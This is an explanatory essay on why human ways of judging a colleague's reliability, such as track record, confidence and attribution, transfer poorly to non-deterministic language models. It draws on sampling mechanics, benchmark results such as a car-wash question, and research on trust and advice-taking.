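# Why human intuitions about trustworthiness transfer poorly to non-deterministic AI systems

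## Trust, reliance and what makes an AI system non-deterministic

Large language models are AI systems that generate text in response to a written request, called a prompt. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Users have to decide when to depend on their output, much as they decide when to depend on a colleague or a doctor. A colleague's correct answer today is decent evidence that they will answer the same question correctly tomorrow. A language model can answer a question correctly and get it wrong a minute later, because many of these systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

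In early 2026, Wunderlich tested whether AI models would tell someone who wants to wash a car to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by the AI vendor Opper). The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right in four of ten identical attempts. In one correct answer, it wrote that the car needs to be at the car wash and concluded, "Therefore, you must drive it there, regardless of the short distance." In a wrong one, it described 50 metres as "a very short distance that would take less than a minute to walk". Both answers are fluent and sound confident, so a user who saw only one could not tell from the prose whether it was correct.

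### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, we would ask whether the user can trust Gemini. Philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their good will towards us, and that we can rely on someone's habits, or fear of being caught, without trusting them. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

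Good will may not be what distinguishes trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections. We seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Most philosophers still accept that trust is reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about what the extra is. When an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner can be disappointed but not betrayed, because they only relied on it.

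Research on organisations supplies a more practical vocabulary. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, counts their model among the most influential in the study of trust in machines. The model names three qualities that make a party trustworthy:

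- ability, meaning the skills the task needs;
- integrity, meaning adherence to principles the trusting person finds acceptable;
- benevolence, meaning a willingness to act in that person's interest.

*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* cites a meta-analysis of 132 studies that supports the scheme across many workplaces. Ability carries over to machines fairly easily. The other two qualities carry over less well, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, since people may not see a machine as having principles or motives. For automation, that review translates the three qualities into how well the system performs, the process it works by, and the purpose it was built for.

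People can decide what to do about the car wash without settling the hard question of whether a chatbot can have good will, but doubts about its ability are enough to make the decision difficult. The decision is about reliance, which means acting on an answer or handing over a task, however one feels about the source. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that the two don't always match. People sometimes have to use a system they distrust, and sometimes trust a system highly without having assessed its advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

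### When relying pays

That definition grades each decision by how the answer turned out, which is exactly what the user doesn't know at the time. A rule for deciding in advance has to work with probabilities. Suppose a right answer gains the user G and a wrong one loses L, both measured against not using the answer at all. If the probability of being right is p, relying has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

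p > L / (L + G).

When a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, the stakes are low. A right formula saves ten minutes, and a wrong one wastes five before the user gives up on it. The threshold for relying on the assistant is therefore 5/(5 + 10), or one third, so even a rather poor assistant is worth using. The stakes are higher when a small firm asks for the last date on which it can cancel a contract. A right answer saves $50 in legal fees, but a wrong one commits the firm to another year at $20,000. The threshold becomes 20,000/20,050, or about 99.75%, which allows one error in roughly 400 answers. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would save the spreadsheet user an average of 8.5 minutes per request, but would lose the firm an average of $1,955.

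Someone who follows this rule will still sometimes accept wrong answers. Each of those is a case of overreliance by the definition above, even though the decision was sensible, so a single bad outcome is weak evidence that a person relies on a system too much. The result of the rule also depends on review, because most of L disappears if a competent person checks the answer before anyone acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as write text. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

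It is hard to know p, the probability that a particular answer is right. A model's average benchmark score may be a poor guide to it, and the sources of variation in the model's answers help explain why.

### How a model comes to give different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text as input.

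Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0, and denying the request −1.0. A sampling decoder in effect spins a wheel on which each option has a slice proportional to its probability. The size of the slices depends on a setting called temperature, written T. For an option with score z, the probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high one flattens them:

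| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

So at a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in fewer than two out of three runs (attempts at the task), even though the scores never change.

Even small chances of departing from the most probable token add up over a long answer. If that token had a 99% probability at every step, the model would choose it every time in a 100-token answer only about 37% of the time. Most departures swap one harmless word for another, but some matter more, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and an early choice can change everything after it. An answer about the car wash that opens by mentioning the 50 metres will probably recommend walking.

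This does not make the model itself random. The decoder's random numbers come from an algorithm, which produces the same sequence again if it starts from the same value (the seed) and conditions are otherwise identical. The decoder can also use no random numbers and always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Services that let users set the temperature to zero usually use greedy decoding, or something close to it, at that setting.

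Even at that setting, answers to the same prompt often differ, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how fast software chooses its order of addition based on the shape of the calculation, which depends on the batch. If two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, a change in the last digit can swap them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

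According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, nearly all such services give varying outputs mainly because server load changes, and batch size changes with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same batch on the same machine would normally give the same result, so strictly speaking no chance is involved. But users can't see who else is sending requests, so for them the system is still non-deterministic.

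The effects can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost vanished in a more precise number format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine for attention, one part of the calculation, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Engineers can remove much of this variation with higher precision or specially written routines, but both require more computation.

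A model can vary its wording and still reach the same conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether the conclusion changed too. They took 500 disputes from US appeals cases in which the judges had split, and put each one to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the answers weighed the arguments differently. The models date from 2024 and the questions were hard by design, so the percentages are a poor guide to routine legal queries today. Newer models are inconsistent too. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five attempts at each task, at temperature zero where the service allowed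 it, and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt.

An agent's results can also vary for reasons outside the model, such as when a web page changes between runs, a database times out, or a search returns different documents. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* adds that an identical prompt can start to give different results when the provider releases a new version of the model, which users may never notice.

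### Three kinds of unpredictability

What users experience as "it's unpredictable" covers three separate things, and the car wash question happens to show all of them.

A model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in four runs out of ten, and Wunderlich recorded seven out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5. The useful measure is the success probability, the share of runs that would succeed if the same task were repeated many times. Some models are much more consistent than others. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) submitted each of 45 symptom descriptions ten times at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's o4-mini-high gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others on 20 of the 45 cases. For each case, GPT-4.5-preview was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

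A model may respond differently to two wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled injected technical faults well but did poorly on paraphrases like these. The instructions that a company places around a chatbot user's question, which the user rarely sees, can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) kept the car wash question fixed, with the distance at 100 metres, and varied the accompanying instructions. Given only a short instruction to reason in a set structure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 20 of 20 runs, and in 100 of 100 when the test was extended. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 runs with one and 0 of 20 with the other.

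AI systems can do well on tasks that people find hard and badly on tasks that people find easy, a pattern known as uneven or jagged capability. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 everyday requests they had written, each with a hidden impossibility, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. All the models came from families that handle difficult mathematics and programming, but the best avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases. They kept requests that a model had already failed, so the score measures a weak spot, not how often models fail in ordinary use. People make similar mistakes, and only 71.5% of the 10,000 who answered Wunderlich's question chose to drive, which was the correct answer.

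Strictly speaking, non-determinism means only variation between runs. A fully deterministic model would work like an enormous lookup table, with one fixed output for every possible prompt. The table could still hold a right answer under one phrasing and a wrong answer under another, or a correct proof alongside bad advice about a car wash. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models were wrong in all ten runs, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Making a system deterministic helps an engineer reproduce a fault. It does much less for someone with a new question, who still can't tell whether the model gets that wording and that task right.

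A trustworthy estimate of p attached to each answer would help that person. Many systems can report their confidence in numbers or words, and these reports can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that attached 80% to every answer, and was right on 80% of them, would have perfect calibration and no discrimination. The spreadsheet user, with a threshold of one third, could accept all of its answers, but the firm with the contract could accept none, because it couldn't identify the few that were nearly certain to be right. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on their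 customer-service tasks, but it has not improved on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, and in some of the newest models it has become worse.

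## How people judge competence and reliability in one another

An employer who hands a task to a new colleague doesn't know p, the probability of success, any better than a chatbot user does. The employer has to guess it from earlier work, the way the colleague speaks, or a former boss's reference. Each of these is a cue, an observable sign of a quality people can't see. Psychologists have studied for more than half a century how people interpret such cues, and philosophers have asked which ones non-experts should use.

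### From one performance to an ability

Suppose the new colleague fixes a software bug that has defeated the rest of the team. Most people would conclude that she is a good programmer. If she had failed, they would have concluded little, since good programmers also fail on hard bugs. In *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979), Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained this difference by proposing that people hold assumptions, or schemas, about the range of behaviour open to someone at each level of a trait. On this account, an able person may do badly because of tiredness, boredom or bad luck, but an unable person can't do very well however hard they try. People therefore take one impressive success to rule out low ability, but see a failure as consistent with almost any level of ability.

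The asymmetry reverses for honesty. A dishonest person behaves honestly most of the time, because honesty is usually beneficial, but an honest person isn't supposed to steal even when stealing would be. People therefore give one theft more weight than many days of honest behavior. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how Reeder and other colleagues later tested both halves of the model. Participants doubted that a very unintelligent person could pass for a highly intelligent one, but found the reverse easier to imagine. They also thought a very dishonest person would more readily try to act honestly for a reward than a very honest person would try to act dishonestly for one.

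John Skowronski and Donal Carlston gave a more general account in the late 1980s, in *Social Judgment and Social Memory* and a later review. They argued that people weigh a behaviour by how diagnostic it is, meaning how much more likely it is from someone who has the trait than from someone who lacks it. Both asymmetries follow from these probabilities, so no special rule is needed for ability or honesty.

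Suppose, for illustration, that good programmers fix this kind of bug in 40% of attempts and poor ones in 2%, and that the team initially gives the new colleague a 50% chance of being good. If she fixes it, the probability that she is good becomes 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or 95%. If she fails, it becomes 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98), or 38%. The success moves the estimate by 45 points and the failure by only 12. On a trivial task that good programmers complete 99.9% of the time and poor ones 90%, a success raises the estimate only from 50% to 53%, while a failure drops it to 1%. This is why people forgive an expert for failing to solve a hard problem but are alarmed when the same expert gets something elementary wrong.

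The evidence that people judge this way is mixed. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, thought that earlier experiments were too artificial because they often presented a list of traits or acts all at once. They asked students at Lund University to imagine moving into a new neighbourhood. A computer showed eight neighbours, each with a name and a photograph, and revealed ten things each had done, one at a time. After each item, the students rated the neighbour on a slider from 0 to 100. In the competence experiment, with 96 students, one neighbour might always win at Trivial Pursuit and another might forget to pack warm clothes for a winter holiday. Between the first and last items, ratings of the mostly competent neighbours rose by 18.3 points and ratings of the mostly incompetent ones fell by 19.8. The schema model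 predicts a larger change for the competent neighbours, but the difference was not significant.

A parallel experiment with 72 students compared warm acts with cold ones, and again both kinds changed ratings by similar amounts. In the students' predictions of the neighbours' future behaviour, past warmth counted for more than past coldness, the opposite of what the schema model would suggest. However, warmth is broader than honesty, so this tests the second half of the model only loosely. A third experiment combined the two dimensions, and the predicted asymmetries did not appear there either. The only result that favoured the model was in forecasts of future competence, where past successes counted slightly more than past failures, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance.

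Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately chose mild, everyday acts, whereas one of the classic studies included a man who murdered his grandmother. That difference may explain much of the disagreement. Plenty of people with ordinary abilities can memorise a shopping list, so on Skowronski and Carlston's account, doing so should count for little as evidence of ability. Rusconi and colleagues also found that people judge moderate traits differently from extreme ones. Their participants thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly, which is the reverse of the classic pattern for honesty. For competence, the classic pattern held, and participants expected able people to show the wider range of behaviour. The safest reading is that a striking success carries special weight in judgements of ability, but that people don't give every small success that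 weight.

Later evidence can also undo a first impression quite fast. Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, sent people with managerial experience a few facts a day for six days about an imaginary employee and an imaginary holiday house. Facts that contradicted earlier ones moved ratings more than an even weighing of all the facts would justify, especially when the news turned from good to bad. The researchers had predicted that people would cling to their first impressions, and they built their explanation after seeing the data. Most of the employee's bad acts were moral lapses, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge ability. But in the second and better-controlled experiment, people revised their views of the employee and the house in much the same way. If that holds generally, people apply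 these habits of judgement to things as well as to each other.

### The person or the circumstances

Before treating a performance as evidence of someone's ability, an observer has to decide whether that person caused it. Harold Kelley's covariation principle, from *Attribution Theory in Social Psychology* (1967), is the standard account of how people do this. They look for the cause that is present when the effect is present and absent when it is absent. Suppose an analyst makes an error in a tax spreadsheet. Her manager, following Kelley's principle, would ask about consistency (does she make errors in this spreadsheet on other occasions?), distinctiveness (does she make them only here, or in other work too?) and consensus (do other analysts make them here as well?).

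| Consistency | Distinctiveness | Consensus | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Something about Maya |
| High | High | High | Something about the spreadsheet |
| Low | Either | Either | Something about that occasion |

If the error happened only once, the manager will look for a temporary cause, such as a bad night or an interruption. With people there usually is one, even if nobody finds it.

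The principle describes what a careful observer would do with plenty of information. Leslie McArthur tested it in *The How and What of Why* (1972) by giving people short descriptions of an event along with all three kinds of information. They used all three, but consensus had the weakest influence. In practice, the manager may have seen only one spreadsheet and not know how others would have done, which leaves nothing to compare. For such cases, Kelley added the discounting principle, under which observers should not credit a behaviour to the person when something in the situation could also have produced it.

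People often infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain, a tendency known as the correspondence bias. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) compare it to concluding that a balloon contains helium because it rose on a windy day. In the best-known experiment, by Edward Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, others that a debate coach had assigned it. Students in the second group still thought the essay partly reflected the writer's own opinion, though much less strongly than the first group did.

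People also overlook circumstances when they judge ability. In *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) assigned students at random to ask or answer questions in a quiz. The questioners wrote difficult questions from their own knowledge, so they could never look ignorant, while the contestants inevitably got many wrong. Contestants and onlookers had watched the rules being set up, but they still judged the questioners to be more knowledgeable.

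One explanation is that people first label the behaviour ("he did well"), then infer a trait from it ("he is clever"), and only then correct for the circumstances, which takes effort. In *The Role of Contextual Constraints and Chronic Expectancies on Behavior Categorizations*, Weary, Reich and Tobin (2001) showed students a silent five-minute film of an eleven-year-old boy assembling block puzzles, in which it was hard to see how well he was doing. Half the students read on a card that he had met the time limits, and the other half read that he hadn't. Students who also had to remember an eight-digit number judged his general intelligence in line with the card. Those with nothing to memorise seem to have corrected for how little evidence the card and film gave them. Gilbert and Malone doubt that any one mechanism explains every case of the bias, and they distinguish four, including not knowing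 about the situation. An onlooker who doesn't know that a task was easy, or that a colleague supplied the answer, can't correct for it, however hard they try.

### Confidence

It is easier to judge how sure a person sounds than to gather their track record, which takes time. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) gave college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Stone explained in a statement from Wake Forest University that people believe the more confident adviser has been right more often, even when that isn't so.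 Price and Stone called this mental shortcut the confidence heuristic.

Using confidence as a shortcut for judging knowledge can work well. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe two friends choosing between two restaurants. One has heard a reliable report about both, the other knows nothing, and each would rather eat together than apart. If people speak with a confidence that matches their evidence, the less certain friend does best to go along with the more certain one, and neither has to explain anything.

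Their first experiment tested this with 56 students in pairs, whose earnings depended on both partners' choices. Each pair looked at the same nine photographs and tried to pick out a suspect. In the key trials, one partner had a good police likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but not show each other the likenesses. As the theory predicted, better evidence made people more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. A later experiment, with geometric shapes in place of faces, found similar effects whether the partners met in person or typed messages to each other. Written words can evidently convey enough confidence to persuade, even without tone of voice or posture.

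People can stop relying on confidence once they see a confident person make a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) presented people with two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. At first people found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, and now found the unsure witness more credible (as summarised in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine). From further experiments of this kind, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people presume confidence to be a valid cue until they have evidence about calibration, and then go by calibration, which favours a witness who was unsure about what they got wrong.

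Whether this correction happens depends on how easily people can find out who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had students estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. When students learned the true weight each time, they gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest ratings for credibility. In a second experiment with 377 people, those who received no feedback moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, and it made no difference whether the adviser was right.

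Other participants in that experiment could buy feedback for one lottery ticket. Among those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, against 35% of those with a confident adviser. The adviser's confidence therefore reduced the checking that could have shown it was misplaced. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* reports two experiments in which participants were swayed most by other people's confidence when they were unsure of their own answers.

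Even when others learn how an overconfident person actually performed, that person can escape blame by never having made a definite claim. In an experiment from *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a paid task from two candidates, one confident and one cautious. Some read a written statement in which the confident candidate said he had done excellently in a practice round. Others watched a video in which he didn't mention the practice round but sprawled across neighbouring chairs and spoke in a firm voice. Just over two thirds of each group picked him. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the boast, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the video still chose the confident one. Tenney and colleagues attributed the difference to plausible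 deniability, since the candidate's posture didn't commit him to a score. In a later experiment they tied the confident manner to a specific claim about performance, and it then hurt the candidate's chances as much as a verbal claim did.

People also vary in how far they use the heuristic. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by varying their confidence between them. This is a sensible cue, because someone who knows the limits of their knowledge should be surer about some questions than others.

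### Vigilance and the choice between experts

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, treats these habits as part of a wider defence against error and deception. Speakers would exploit listeners who believed everything, and would have no reason to talk to listeners who believed nothing. Communication can last only if it benefits both sides on average, so the paper argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some check whether the speaker is competent and well disposed, and others check whether a claim fits with what the listener already believes. When a trusted person says something implausible, the listener has to give up either the belief it contradicts or some of the trust.

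On this view, people can risk trusting others because they stay vigilant. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a busy street, where people pass close to strangers without worry because everyone is watching for possible collisions, mostly without noticing it. This vigilance starts early in life. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* describes confidence as a compelling sign of knowledge even for young children, although a repeated history of overconfidence can come to signal incompetence.

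Researchers disagree about how well the defence works. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in the early 1990s that people who were interrupted while reading statements marked as false tended to remember them later as true, which suggests that people believe a statement first and doubt it only with effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that readers in such experiments had no reason to care whether the statements were true, and that vigilance increases when a claim matters to the listener. The results on bought feedback seem to count against this reply, since those participants had money at stake and most still didn't check a confident adviser.

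Sometimes the listener can't assess the content at all. A patient whose two specialists disagree about an operation lacks the knowledge to settle the question. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could still make a justified choice between them, and identified five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how each answers the other's;
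- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what third parties who can judge expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials;
- signs that an expert has an interest or a bias in the matter;
- each expert's track record.

Goldman discusses weaknesses in all of these. A novice can't evaluate the technical premises of an argument, but may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. But this test also favors quick and polished speakers. Counting how many experts agree works only if they reached their views with some independence. If a hundred people repeat whatever a guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word.

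Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can often judge them, because many expert claims become checkable with time. Someone who knows no astronomy can't verify the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can go outside on the day and look. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things probably knows something the novice doesn't, and deserves some credit on related questions the novice can't check.

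### When the cues are valid

These cues are reliable among people only because of three facts about people and their societies, and none of the three clearly holds for language models.

A person's past success predicts future success only if their ability is fairly stable. Human skill mostly does last from one day to the next, although people are less consistent than they think. *Noise*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, gives examples. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

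Success at one task is a guide to another only if the skills involved tend to go together. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and researchers have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. The correlations are far from perfect, and a fine surgeon may be a poor investor. Skills are more closely linked when one builds on the other, so someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions. People tend to infer too much from such links. In the third experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues, students rated warm neighbours as more competent than cold ones, although the acts that made them seem warm had nothing to do with competence.

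Confidence is informative when people who bluff lose money, customers or reputation, and when they share enough of the listener's interests to want the listener to be right. Pulford and colleagues contrast their two friends with a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car is good for another five years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the confident tone. Competition can make overclaiming worse. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to appear more certain than their rivals. Voters who take confidence as a sign of competence may then elect incompetent leaders.

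How well an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy depends heavily on such conditions. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that psychologists were too sweeping when they told courts for years that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Under proper testing conditions, they found, a witness who is highly confident at the first identification is surprisingly accurate. Proper conditions include a line-up in which the suspect doesn't stand out, an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect, and a record of the witness's confidence made on the spot. By the time of the trial, the police may have told a hesitant witness that he or she picked the right man, and the witness may sound completely certain. Courts have convicted many innocent people on the word of confident witnesses.

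### How accurate the judgements are

People can use advice poorly even when they know how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants followed some advisers more than others, which generally improved their results. But they fell well short of the best decisions they could have made with the same information, partly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. Telling them how good each adviser was, and how good they were themselves, did not remove these errors.

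Job interviews are a harder test, because employers have to judge a stranger's ability from a short conversation and researchers can later compare that judgment with the person's work. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms a general impression. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) pooled decades of research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and estimated the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones.

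These figures are easier to grasp as choices between two candidates. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the candidate who does better in an unstructured interview would be the better worker about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a structured interview, this would rise to about 64%. Researchers disagree about the exact numbers. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave a correlation of 0.38 for unstructured interviews, or about 62%. Firms never see how the people they rejected would have performed, so researchers have to adjust for this, and Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier adjustments were too large. Both reviews, however, rank structured interviews above unstructured ones.

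A free conversation is a poor way to judge job candidates because it happens only once, it tests talking more than the job itself, and candidates have good reason to overclaim to someone who can't check until after hiring them. Asking everyone the same questions partly fixes this by supplying what Kelley called consensus. An interviewer who has heard ten people answer the same question can tell whether a good answer is rare.

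Interviewers seldom notice when an interview is uninformative. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades from background information that included their earlier grades. For some predictions, they also interviewed the student. The interviews made the predictions worse, apparently because a vivid but uninformative conversation distracted the interviewers from the earlier grades. In one version, the interviewee secretly answered questions by a random rule, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as those who had heard real answers. In a further study, participants said they would prefer an interview with random answers to no interview.

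## Why one correct answer says little about the next attempt

Suppose a manager watches a new analyst correctly reconcile a messy set of accounts. People often either know how to do a job like this or don't. Say an analyst who knows how succeeds 95% of the time, one who doesn't succeeds 5% of the time, and the manager initially thinks the new analyst is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the analyst knows how from 50% to 95%. The probability that she succeeds next time is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%.

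Now suppose that a language model reconciles the accounts correctly, and that the manager beforehand considered every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of a first success was 50%, as it was for the analyst, but one success raises the chance of a second only to 67%. The only likely explanation for the analyst's success is that she knows how to do the job, whereas a model that gets these accounts right 60% or 70% of the time could easily have produced the same result.

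For both the analyst and the model, one success raises the chance of the next from m to m + v/m, where m and v are the mean and variance of the possible success probabilities. The variance is 0.2025 for the analyst, who is either very good or very bad at the job, and 0.083 for the model. If the manager knew that the model succeeded exactly half the time, like a coin landing heads, the variance would be zero and the manager would learn nothing from a success.

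Real systems seem to fall between these cases. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the term "hold rate" for the share of successes that are followed by another success on the next attempt. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, provides figures for calculating it. A DeepSeek model and a Gemini model each attempted 80 problems three times, with new random noise each time. They solved 22% of the problems on the first attempt. A further attempt succeeded 70% of the time after a first success and 6% of the time after a failure. A GPT model and a Claude model, tested on 20 of the problems, solved half of them on the first attempt. Their further attempts succeeded 85% of the time after a success and 30% of the time after a failure. A first success therefore made another more likely, but even the two stronger models failed to repeat about one success in seven.

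### Two agents with the same average

An agent's success probability varies from task to task, and a benchmark score averages over these probabilities. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a success probability of 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest. Its average is 0.35, although no task has that success probability.

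Researchers use several measures to describe what the average leaves out. For coding, they often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. This suits tasks where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that worked. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for such agents, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. For a task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A benchmark's score on any of these measures is the average over its tasks.

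Two hypothetical agents repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and never solves the other two, while Agent B solves each task on 80% of its attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Majority vote of five runs is right | 80% | 94% |
| Chance of success after one success | 100% | 80% |

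If someone tries each of the ten tasks once, agent A will succeed on eight, and agent B will succeed on eight on average. Agent A's owner then knows which eight tasks to give it and which two to keep away from it. Agent B's owner can't use the results to choose tasks, because the agent may fail tomorrow at any task it completed today.

However, agent B is easier to improve. A majority vote is right if at least three of the five runs are right, so agent B's occasional errors are usually outvoted. Agent A makes the same two errors in every run, so voting doesn't help it. Voting also requires answers that software can compare before anyone acts on them. It works for a tax calculation, but not for issuing a refund, because each of the five runs would issue one.

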